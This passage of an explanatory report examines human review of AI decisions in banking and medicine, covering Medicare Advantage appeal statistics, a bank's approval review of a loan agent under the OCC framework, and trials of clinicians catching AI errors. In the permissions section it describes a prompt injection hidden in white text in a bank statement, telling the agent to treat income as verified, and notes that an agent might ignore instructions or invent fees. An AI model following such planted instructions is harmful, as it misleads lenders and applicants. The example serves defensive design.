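The pattern is starker in nursing care after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined requests in June 2024 for short-term care in skilled nursing facilities. The 19 insurers in the review denied 12% of the requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

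The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused necessary care, and raised concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, replied that the findings don't account for wide variations in the cost and quality of such care, Connole reports. Those variations may explain why insurers scrutinise these requests, but not why they reverse nearly every denial that someone appeals.

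Appeals succeed less often elsewhere. In traditional Medicare, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of the appeals, according to KFF. For inpatient rehabilitation in Medicare Advantage, some overturn rates ranged from 14% to 86%, according to the American Hospital Association. None of these figures separates denials involving AI from the rest, so they are evidence about how well appeals correct mistakes in general.

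Winning an appeal also fails to undo some of the harm. A stroke patient who gets a rehabilitation place after a two-week appeal has still missed two weeks of therapy.

There appear to be no comparable public figures for refused borrowers. Regulation B does not entitle an American applicant to have a refusal reconsidered, though the plumber in Britain can demand this if software alone refused her. If the bank lends to her three weeks later, and she would have earned £200 each working day with a van, the refusal has cost her £3,000. She could try another lender sooner, but if it reads the same bank statements with similar software, it may refuse her for the same reason.

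### Four mistakes compared

Whether anyone contests a mistake depends largely on who can see it. Four mistakes that AI might make in banking and medicine differ widely on this:

| Mistake | Who is likely to notice | What correction restores | What it may not restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed cancer | Possibly nobody until symptoms appear | Treatment from then on | The chance to treat it early |
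| A wrong dose | A pharmacist, or the patient if he feels ill | The right dose next time | Injury from doses already taken |
| A frozen bank account | The customer, at the first declined payment | Access to the money | A missed rent payment or a lost sale |
| A wrongly approved loan | Often nobody until repayments stop | Easier terms or a write-off | Money already repaid, and a damaged credit record |

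The frozen account is the easiest to reverse, if the customer can reach the bank. The missed cancer is the hardest, because the patient believes she is well and has no reason to ask for a second opinion. Whether a wrong dose can be reversed depends on the drug. Too much lisinopril for a day or two may only make a patient dizzy, but taking methotrexate, an arthritis medicine, every day instead of once a week can be fatal.

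Institutions can make some decisions more reversible. A clinic can renew a prescription for 30 days instead of 90 or hold it until the evening, and a bank can delay a large transfer to a new recipient by an hour. In the model, an autonomous system leaves $180 of uncorrected harm per case if 10% of its errors are undone, and $20 if 90% are. That reduction is larger than a reviewer who catches half the errors would achieve. But a delay helps only if someone checks the prescription or transfer in the meantime.

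### Approvals and refusals

Institutions often let software approve requests and have people handle the refusals, partly because there are far fewer refusals. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers approved 48.7 million requests in full and denied 4.1 million in full or in part. At the model's $15 a case, reviewing every request would have cost about $790 million, while reviewing only the denials would have cost about $62 million.

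Another reason is that an institution finds out about its wrong approvals. When a borrower stops paying, the lender loses money and can use that information to correct its model, but it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An underwriter who phones the plumber can supply some of the missing information. The inequality includes everyone's gains and losses, but the bank pays for the review and the plumber bears most of the harm of a wrong refusal, so a bank that counted only its own costs would review too few refusals.

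The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures US mortgage lenders against default, divides the work between a scoring system and the lenders' underwriters. According to *TOTAL Scorecard*, from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which runs the FHA, the system returns either "Accept" or "Refer". After an "Accept", the FHA will normally insure the loan without a manual underwriting review. After a "Refer", one of the lender's underwriters must assess the application. Under the policy in HUD's *FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard*, no borrower should be denied solely because of the score.

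After an "Accept", an underwriter must still assess the property's valuation, and the lender is not allowed to approve the mortgage on the score alone. When HUD wrote the scorecard into its regulations in 2003, it affirmed that lenders remained solely responsible for the underwriting decision.

The FHA has also found that some automated approvals were too risky. Under HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 2013-05* (2013), lenders had to change an "Accept" to a "Refer" if the borrower had a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. HUD had replaced that rule by March 2019, when it changed the scorecard to address similar combinations of low scores and high debts. According to Cooley and Booth-Dornfeld's *HUD updates FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard* (2019), HUD expected the change to send more loans to underwriters.

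FHA insurance weakens the usual reason for trusting lenders with approvals, which is that they lose money when a borrower defaults. The insurance covers much of that loss, but the borrower may still lose her home. The same problem arises with any lender that profits from high interest and fees before its customers run into trouble. Borrowers rarely contest an approval, so an unaffordable loan may stay uncorrected for longer than a wrongful refusal.

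In prescribing, a wrong approval is often more dangerous than a wrong refusal. If the software refuses to renew the lisinopril, the man will probably call the clinic when his tablets run low. If it renews them despite the spironolactone, he may notice nothing until his potassium is dangerously high. An insurer's approval follows a clinician's judgment, but the software may be the only check on whether the treatment is still suitable. If a clinic divided the work as insurers do, its physician would review the refusals, and unsafe renewals would go to the pharmacy without review.

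Employers have a reason to divide the work the other way round, with a recruiter reading only the applications that software scores highly and the software rejecting everyone else alone. This costs least when 500 people apply for one job. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, says that human involvement must cover every candidate, "not just those who score highly".

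### What a case-by-case calculation leaves out

The model treats errors as unrelated, but 20 errors in 1,000 cases could all come from one fault, such as the AI misreading gaps in self-employed people's income. An underwriter who phones a few of these applicants may spot the pattern, and the bank can then correct the AI for everyone. An underwriter who interprets the gaps as the AI does will miss all 20 errors. One successful complaint may also lead the bank to reopen every similar refusal, so later correction can fix more errors than the number of individual appeals suggests.

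Averages can also hide unfairness between groups. The inspector general found that Medicare Advantage insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. The overall denial rate of 12% doesn't show this gap. Part of the gap may have a legitimate reason, and the inspector general recommended investigating it. Reversibility can also differ between groups, since a patient with family help and a well-staffed clinic is more likely to appeal than one who lives alone.

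The inequality also leaves out the value of having a person answer for the decision. A customer may value an explanation from someone who considered her case, even if that person rarely changes the result. Pan accepts that a bank may still need a human checkpoint for audit or accountability when reviewers rarely intervene, but he expects the bank to be able to explain what risk the checkpoint controls.

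## How does an approval review turn an autonomous proposal into an assisted one?

Before a bank launches an AI system, staff from risk, compliance, legal and technology review the proposal, and this is usually when the bank decides which human checkpoints the system will have. Suppose the consumer-lending team at a US national bank wants an AI agent to handle applications for personal loans of up to $15,000. The agent, which would run on an outside developer's language model, would assess each application, approve or refuse the loan and email the applicant the result. The bank receives 2,000 of these applications a month. In a trial on old applications, the agent approved 55%, refused 35% and marked 10% as uncertain.

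The bank's approvers have no official checklist, but the closest thing to one is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the agency's examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. It creates no new duties. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Approvers still have reason to work through it, because examiners may ask the same questions at the bank's next examination.

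The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of a failure grow. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. The approvers will therefore care more about what the loan agent can do than about how advanced it is.

### Stating the purpose

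The lending team wrote that the agent would "handle personal-loan applications from start to finish". Nobody could check whether an agent was staying within that description. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC suggests stating a system's boundaries "in terms that can be tested" and separating what the system may do alone from what needs approval. A statement of boundaries may also cover what the system is not designed to do and which data it may use.

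The approvers ask the team to rewrite the purpose. The agent may now assess complete applications for personal loans of up to $15,000, using the application form, one credit report and 12 months of bank statements. It may not set interest rates, offer other products or negotiate.

The second purpose statement rules out something the team wanted. Suppose a woman asks for $12,000 and the agent calculates that she can afford only $8,000. Under the first statement, the agent might have offered her the smaller loan, as many lenders would. The second doesn't allow that offer, and the OCC suggests that a bank may treat such an action as a control failure even when the result appears reasonable. The bank has never tested how the agent negotiates, so one sensible offer is little evidence that later offers will be sensible too.

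### Rating the risk

Steptoe lists seven factors that examiners may consider when they rate a use of AI. The approvers apply them to the agent as the team proposed it, and then to a version in which an underwriter makes the decision:

| Factor | Agent decides | Underwriter decides |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of the decision | Whether the applicant gets the loan | The same |
| Reversibility | The applicant has the refusal before anyone can stop it | The underwriter can discard a wrong draft |
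| Customer or financial impact | Costlier credit for the applicant, or a bad loan for the bank | The same, if the underwriter misses the error |
| Autonomy | The agent acts alone | The agent recommends |
| Sensitivity of the data | Income, debts and spending | The same |
| Explainability | The bank needs accurate reasons for each refusal | The same, including the underwriter's own reasons |
| Provenance | An outside developer's model | The same |

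Adding the underwriter clearly changes only autonomy and reversibility, but that can be enough to lower the rating. The framework has four illustrative tiers, and Tier 1 is the most critical. The OCC's examples put "real-time credit decisioning" in Tier 1 and "SI-assisted underwriting" in Tier 2, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4 as human-controlled use that exposes no customer or financial data.

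National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that the OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or attach fixed controls to each tier. According to the article, examiners may look more closely at high-consequence uses, including real-time credit decisions. A lending team that adds an underwriter may therefore face fewer questions from examiners.

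Whether the review protects applicants depends on the underwriter. Suppose one applicant wants a loan to pay off her credit cards. The agent adds the new loan's payments to her existing card payments, concludes that she can't afford both and recommends a refusal. An underwriter who notices that the loan would replace the card debt can approve it, but one who signs the recommendation without checking it will refuse her the loan.

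### Removing permissions

A bank can tell an agent not to approve loans, but the agent may misread or ignore the instruction. It is safer to give the agent an account in the loan system that cannot record an approval. Security engineers call this principle least privilege: each user or program gets only the access its task requires. The approvers go through the team's requests one at a time:

| Permission requested | Permission granted | Why |
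|---|---|---|
| Read applications, credit reports and bank statements | Read-only access, for open applications | The agent has no reason to change the data or browse other customers' accounts |
| Record a decision in the loan system | Save a recommendation | A recorded decision would take effect without an underwriter |
| Email applicants freely | Request missing documents in fixed wording | The agent might invent a fee or an interest rate |
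| Send approvals and refusals | Draft them | The underwriter may decide differently, or for other reasons |
| Pay out approved loans | None | The bank may not get the money back |

These limits also protect against fraud. An applicant could upload a bank statement with an instruction hidden in white text, telling the agent to treat his income as verified. This is a prompt injection, an attempt to take control of an AI system through the material it reads. A successful injection could end in a payment under the permissions the team requested, but could only produce a bad recommendation under those the approvers granted. An underwriter might catch that by opening the statement and checking the income, but probably won't if they read only the agent's summary.

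Permissions can grow again after approval. National Law Review warns that a vendor may add a new AI function to an existing product without the bank realizing how the risk has changed. The law firm Mayer Brown therefore advises banks to write an agent's limits into the vendor's contract and to send any expansion of the agent's access or autonomy through change control, the bank's formal process for approving changes. The OCC does not require this.

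### Deciding which cases a person sees

The agent can no longer decide anything, so an underwriter has to see all 2,000 applications. The approvers could instead let it approve loans again and send underwriters only the 700 refusals and 200 uncertain cases. They decide against this for now because the bank has no record of how the agent's approvals perform.

Requiring people to review every case creates a staffing problem. The approvers estimate that a proper review takes 12 minutes, so 2,000 reviews take 400 hours a month. The lending team has offered two underwriters, who can each spend 130 hours a month on reviews, which gives them less than eight minutes per case. If they reviewed only the refusals and uncertain cases, they would have about 17 minutes for each. Reviewing everything can therefore leave less time for the cases in which an applicant is about to be refused.

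The approvers ask for a third underwriter, which brings the time per case close to 12 minutes. The OCC framework supports the request because it covers whether a reviewer has the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or change the output. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) also lists volume among the factors that may determine how much human involvement a system needs.

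Capacity is the easiest of the four to quantify. For the others, the approvers can ask whether the underwriters have handled this kind of loan before, whether they see the bank statements themselves, and whether they can overrule the agent without a manager's permission. If overriding the agent takes a form and a countersignature while agreeing takes one click, the bank is making it tedious for underwriters to disagree, even though it pays them to review loans.

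Applicants lose out too, because they wait longer for a decision. Someone applying at nine on a Friday evening would have had an answer within minutes under the original proposal, but now she waits until an underwriter reaches her file the following week.

### Checking the AI developer's terms

The agent runs on another company's model, so the bank has to follow that company's usage policy. Three large developers restrict automated decisions about credit and medical care, but they word the restrictions differently:

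| Policy | Requirement | Scope and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | A qualified professional reviews the advice or decision before it is final, and the user learns that AI was involved | Consumer-facing uses in listed fields, including loan approvals, creditworthiness and healthcare; business-to-business uses and general wellness advice fall outside |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review | The areas include credit, insurance and medicine; a separate rule requires a licensed professional's involvement in tailored medical advice |
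| Google, December 2024 | No automated decisions that materially harm individual rights without human supervision in high-risk fields | The examples include finance, healthcare and insurance; Google may make exceptions, such as where public benefits outweigh the harm |

Anthropic's wording is the strictest about timing because the professional must act before the decision is final. OpenAI requires human review but doesn't specify when. Google's "supervision" could arguably include a human on the loop. Google also limits its rule to harmful decisions, so an agent that only approved small loans might comply without an underwriter. Anthropic's rule explicitly covers loan approvals.

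Developers revise these policies, and a large customer may negotiate different terms, so the approvers need to check the version that applies to their contract. If that version requires human review, the lending team can't avoid it by showing that the agent is accurate.

A bank that builds its own scoring model has no such contract to comply with. This may be one reason it lets a conventional model decide credit card applications in seconds but is reluctant to use an agent built on a language model. However, a developer's policy is weak evidence that review improves decisions, because the developer also wants to limit its liability and protect its reputation.

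### Recording an owner

The approvers name the head of consumer lending as the agent's owner and enter her in the bank's inventory of AI systems. The OCC suggests that such an inventory could link each use of AI to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fallback arrangements. The entry for the loan agent would record that the agent recommends but doesn't decide, that three underwriters review its work, and that they will assess applications without it if it fails.

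Singapore has gone further than the United States in expecting this. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. They call for an inventory that includes the approved modes of use, the training data and the people accountable, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. Institutions should also consider an AI system's autonomy when they assess its risk.

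MAS expects stronger controls for credit decisions than for routine work. A bank that uses AI only to proofread emails or summarise internal meetings needs only basic rules, such as a ban on entering confidential information. It also does not need a dedicated AI committee if its existing governance provides adequate oversight.

The guidelines take effect in two phases. From 7 October 2027, institutions should have their governance, inventories and risk assessments in place. Controls over an AI system's life cycle, including testing, monitoring and human oversight, follow on 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert. A Singapore bank could therefore name an accountable person a year before the regulator expects it to meet the human oversight standards. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, in The Business Times, reports that MAS also plans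 to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance the industry needs for agents.

Naming the owner leaves the agent's powers unchanged. It matters most later, when someone has to notice that the underwriters are falling behind or that the developer has changed the model. The head of consumer lending is a debatable choice of owner because she also has a lending target. The approvers could have chosen a risk officer, who would have less reason to overlook problems but also less control over the underwriters' workload.

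### Setting conditions for more autonomy

In 2024, Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, compared widening an AI system's role to the development of electronic trading, where software first supplied information to human traders, then worked alongside them, and finally traded on their behalf. He urged banks to establish controls and accountability before they "open a gate" to the next phase, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024).

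After six months without incidents, the lending team asks to move the loan agent to its next phase, in which it would approve loans of up to $5,000 by itself. The approvers object that there may be no known incidents only because nobody has looked for any, so they set a test. Underwriters will assess a random sample of 600 applications that the agent would approve, without seeing its recommendation, and the bank will count the approvals that the underwriters consider seriously wrong.

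Suppose they find no errors in 600 independent cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.5%. The bank can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 0.5%. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 would rule out only rates above about 3%. Even a rate of 0.5% would mean one or two seriously wrong approvals a month if 300 applications a month fell under the new limit.

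The underwriters may share the agent's blind spots, so the approvers also want repayment data, which can take a year or more to collect. If the developer replaces the underlying model in that time, some of the data will be about a system that no longer exists.

They also require the agent to stop automatically if its approval rate moves outside a set range, a simple form of what engineers call a circuit breaker. The bank must also show in a drill that it can find every customer affected by a given error. The OCC similarly suggests that after a failure, banks may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and independently verify that the correction is complete.

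Underwriters keep handling refusals for longer, because the bank can only find out how many refused applicants would have repaid by lending to some of them. Without that experiment, the team may never gather the evidence it needs to let the agent refuse alone.

After the review, the proposal looks like this:

| Stage | What the agent loses | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Counteroffers, interest rates and other products | A new proposal, tested separately |
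| Rating | Real-time decisions | Evidence from the assisted version |
| Permissions | Recording decisions, sending notices and paying out | The next gate, one permission at a time |
| Cases | All decisions, including easy approvals | The 600-case test and repayment data |
| Developer's terms | Decisions without human review, if the contract forbids them | A different contract or model |

The approvers' conditions matter as much as their cuts to the proposal. If they had written only "human approval required", the lending team would not know what to measure, and there would be no date for reconsidering the requirement. Three underwriters might still be reading every application in 2030, even if they had never caught a mistake.

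### The same review in a clinic

A clinic could apply the same steps to a proposed agent that renews prescriptions for any long-term medicine and sends them to the pharmacy. The medical director might narrow the agent's purpose to blood-pressure medicines for adults whose dose has not changed in a year. If she rates a wrong renewal as hard to reverse, she might also remove the agent's access to the pharmacy and have a physician sign every renewal.

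The agent may still ask each patient whether another doctor has prescribed anything new. It could also book a blood test that a physician's standing order already covers. Both would help with the man on lisinopril, whose record doesn't show his spironolactone. The agent gains a useful task in the review, because the clinic's physicians rarely have time to ask every patient about new prescriptions from other doctors.

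The AMA's October 2026 framework for agentic AI supports widening an agent's role in stages, on the principle that clinical authority should be earned through evidence. The director could compare the agent's drafts with physicians' independent decisions for one medicine at a time. Good results with lisinopril would not justify autonomous renewals of warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose needs frequent adjustment. Utah has used a staged release for AI prescribing. In most other places, even excellent evidence would not let the clinic remove physician approval, because licensing law allows only people to prescribe.

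### Other reasons to narrow a system

Every cut at the bank was meant to reduce harm, but approvers also have personal reasons to require review. Suppose that reviewing the loan agent's work costs $360,000 a year, or $15 per application, and prevents $200,000 of harm. The bank and its customers would together be $160,000 better off without the review. An approver who let the agent work without it would probably get no share of that gain, but her name would be on the approval if a newspaper found out that the agent had wrongly refused 50 people. She doesn't face the same risk of bad press if she insists on review and some applicants have to wait until Monday.

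The lending team pushes in the opposite direction because it wants to launch, and an approver who rejects every proposal may find that colleagues stop bringing them to her. An assisted version suits both sides, since the team gets its agent and the approver can point to a safeguard. They may agree to it without anyone estimating how many errors the underwriters will catch.

The "assisted" label can also make approval easier than it should be. A team that expects a hard approval review may call its system "underwriting support", add a sign-off button and assign few people to review cases. An approver can test the label by asking how many reviewers there will be and what would happen to the backlog if they began rejecting one case in five.

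An assisted design also shifts some of the blame to the human reviewer. Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), part of the state's policy on AI use, a reviewer should be able to say before release, "If this is wrong, it's on me". The form doesn't cover lending or medicine, but a bank that adopted the same standard would give its approvers a strong personal reason to prefer an underwriter's signature to a decision made by AI alone.

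It is hard to say how much these incentives matter in practice, because there is little direct evidence of approvers' reasoning. There appears to be no published survey or interview study that asks compliance staff why they narrowed particular AI proposals. Most commentary on the OCC framework comes from law firms, which can explain what examiners may ask but not why an approver narrowed a proposal. Burmeister, Kettemann and Schulz (2025), who studied human involvement in consumer lending, found little empirical understanding of the real-world conditions that affect such decisions.

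The history of machine learning at banks offers some indirect evidence. FinRegLab (2026), a US research organisation, notes that financial institutions began using machine learning decades ago for purposes such as fraud detection, but that its use in credit underwriting has grown more slowly, particularly at banks, for regulatory and technical reasons. Speed probably explains part of the difference, since a person can't check a card payment in the second before it goes through, whereas a loan applicant can wait. Regulation may explain another part, because a lender must give reasons for refusing credit. Potential harm alone does not explain the difference, since fraud software can hurt customers too, for example by blocking a genuine payment.

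Approvers' own records would be better evidence. Banks and hospitals could compare their stated reasons for requiring human review with the errors that reviewers later caught. If an approver required an underwriter to protect applicants from wrong refusals, the bank should be able to count how many refusals the underwriter reversed and how many of those borrowers repaid their loans.

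## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes?

Few hospitals publish records of the errors their reviewers catch, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says that keeping a human in the loop relies on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, and that they do not always do so. Experiments whose results seem to conflict on this point have often compared different things.

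### Three comparisons

Suppose a clinic's physicians diagnose 74 of 100 difficult cases correctly by themselves and 76 with advice from an AI, while the AI alone gets 90 right. A researcher who compared only the physicians' scores with and without the AI would conclude that the assisted workflow works, but would not learn that the AI gets 14 more cases right without the physicians.

A more direct test is to have a physician review the AI's 100 answers. If she corrects four of the ten wrong answers but changes two of the 90 right ones to wrong ones, the score rises from 90 to 92.

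| Comparison | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Clinician with AI against clinician alone | Whether a clinic should give its physicians the AI |
| Clinician with AI against AI alone | Whether the pair does better than an autonomous system |
| AI output after review against the same output before review | How many errors a reviewer removes, and how many she adds |

An approver considering whether to limit an autonomous system to assisting clinicians needs to know how a clinician using the AI compares with the AI alone, or how clinicians' review changes the AI's output. Most trials with real patients don't answer this, because they compare clinicians with and without AI.

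Some studies compare AI with physicians without having the physicians review the AI's answers. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians scored 15.9% on 302 of them. In another study, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. AI can evidently outperform a physician working alone on hard cases, but these results don't show whether a physician would have caught o3's errors in the other 40%.

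### Physicians given wrong diagnoses

Researchers can measure automation bias by planting errors in the AI's advice. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

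Physicians therefore missed some errors that they could have caught with a hint about where to look. But the hints were ratings from three other language models, so software did part of the checking. If the ratings are that useful, a clinic could also use them to choose which cases a physician sees, instead of having her see every case with their help.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial of how flawed AI advice affects diagnosis. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o on six written cases, and the other half received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with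 error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

The training clearly didn't protect the physicians, but the result is more favorable to human review than it looks. If the physicians with flawed advice did as well as their colleagues on the three cases without planted errors, their leading diagnosis must have been right in about 62% of the other three. Software acting alone would have got all three wrong, assuming each planted error changed its leading diagnosis. Careful checking may not explain all of the 62%. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the rest couldn't have been misled by its recommendations.

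Both trials build on an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They were given suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

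Software that simply applied those suggestions would have been right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how the radiologists compared. For the inexperienced group, 70% of 79.7% plus 30% of 19.8% gives about 62%:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Estimated total | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
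| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 70% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 70% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 70% |

On this estimate, review by very experienced radiologists barely improved the ratings, and review by less experienced radiologists made them worse. The very experienced radiologists corrected nearly half of the wrong suggestions, but they also gave a wrong rating in about 18% of the cases where the suggestion was right. If the software had been more accurate, with 36 of the 40 suggestions right, even their review would have made the ratings worse. They would have scored about 79%, compared with 90% for the software alone.

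The estimate is probably too harsh on the radiologists. Two readers can reasonably differ by one step on the scale without affecting the patient. The researchers also chose the error rate, so it doesn't describe any real product.

### Messages to patients

Many US physicians already review AI drafts every day. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer patients' messages. The article also covers an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) that tested this kind of review. Twenty primary-care physicians edited and "sent" 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients, and four of the drafts contained significant errors.

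In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed four faulty drafts written by an AI. On average, they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four drafts. One draft treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and only five physicians noticed. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, and 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

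A separate study, Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, reports that 7% of AI-generated replies, or 70 in every 1,000, would have been unsafe if left unedited. Physicians who missed two-thirds of these would stop about 23 and send about 47. Their review would prevent some harm, but far less than a patient might expect on seeing a physician's name under the message.

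These figures are only a rough guide, because the two studies used different drafts and different kinds of error. In Biro's experiment, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. Physicians in practice would meet errors less often, which could make them less watchful. The researchers suggested that a run of good drafts may have had this effect on the participants. On the other hand, participants had no real child to worry about, which may have made them less careful than they would be in practice. The simulation also had no group of physicians writing their own replies, so it can't show whether the AI increased the number of unsafe messages.

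Clinicians don't use most of the replies that AI drafts to patients' messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. An unsent draft can't mislead a patient, though reading it still takes time.

### Telling good advice from bad

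A reviewer has to recognise when the AI is right as well as when it is wrong, because rejecting everything would catch every error but make the AI useless. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues examined how well health workers did this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In each of 660 patient visits, a health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, so the AI's advice could not hurt anyone.

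The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. They were about as likely to move the health worker's tests and prescriptions closer to the physician's as further away. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but they chose which ones to follow only slightly better than chance. They said the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits and reported an error in 0.5%. They may have reported so few errors partly because they had to explain each one.

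These health workers had three years of training. Outside the study, they would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician, who might well have chosen better. Still, the result is a warning for clinics that hope to save money by having less qualified staff review the AI, because those staff may be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

Clinicians can also reject advice they should have followed. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomised trial at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, provide most of the care there. The officers wrote their notes first, and a tool called AI Consult, based on GPT-4o, then checked them in the background and showed a red alert if it detected a potentially harmful mistake.

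An expert panel examined 1,000 of the red alerts. It rated 91.8% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

Excessive trust in the AI can't explain most of these decisions. Suppose the clinicians were wrong in all 195 cases where they fully followed the advice, and all 82 alerts with neutral or unsafe advice also led to unjustified responses. That would still leave at least 439 cases where a clinician departed from good advice without justification. Some may have had reasons they didn't write down, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. But automation bias is only one way for a reviewer to fail, and training physicians to distrust the AI may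 lead them to depart from good advice more often.

### Clinicians with AI against AI alone

A person working with AI can do worse than the AI alone if they add errors as well as remove them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI performed better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses occurred mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating content tended to show gains.

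Combining a person with an AI also tended to improve performance when the person was better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better. This is a problem for the assisted workflow, because reviewers may do the most harm once the AI outperforms them. However, the experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved today's language models, and many were not about medicine.

The best-known medical example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024). Fifty physicians worked through written cases, half with access to GPT-4 and half with only conventional resources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so it must also have outscored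 the physicians with access to it.

Later trials have been more encouraging. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks, and training physicians or designing closer collaboration may bring larger benefits. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested such a collaboration with 70 clinicians, who did better than with conventional resources but no better than the AI alone. This result could reasonably persuade a hospital to give its physicians AI, but it isn't evidence that the physicians improved the AI's diagnoses.

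The order of work may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. That counts against the common design in which the AI drafts and the physician signs. A physician who decided on the lisinopril renewal before seeing the draft would be less likely to defer to it, but she would save less time.

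In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions were more accurate than most of the radiologists, but access to them did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

The researchers found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view and wrongly treated it as independent evidence. For example, a radiologist who sees a faint shadow and suspects pneumonia becomes much more confident when the AI predicts it too, although the AI's prediction may be based on the same shadow. They concluded that unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI than to both.

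The radiologists did improve when they received the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. A physician who asks the man on lisinopril about new medicines has the same advantage.

### What happened to the patients

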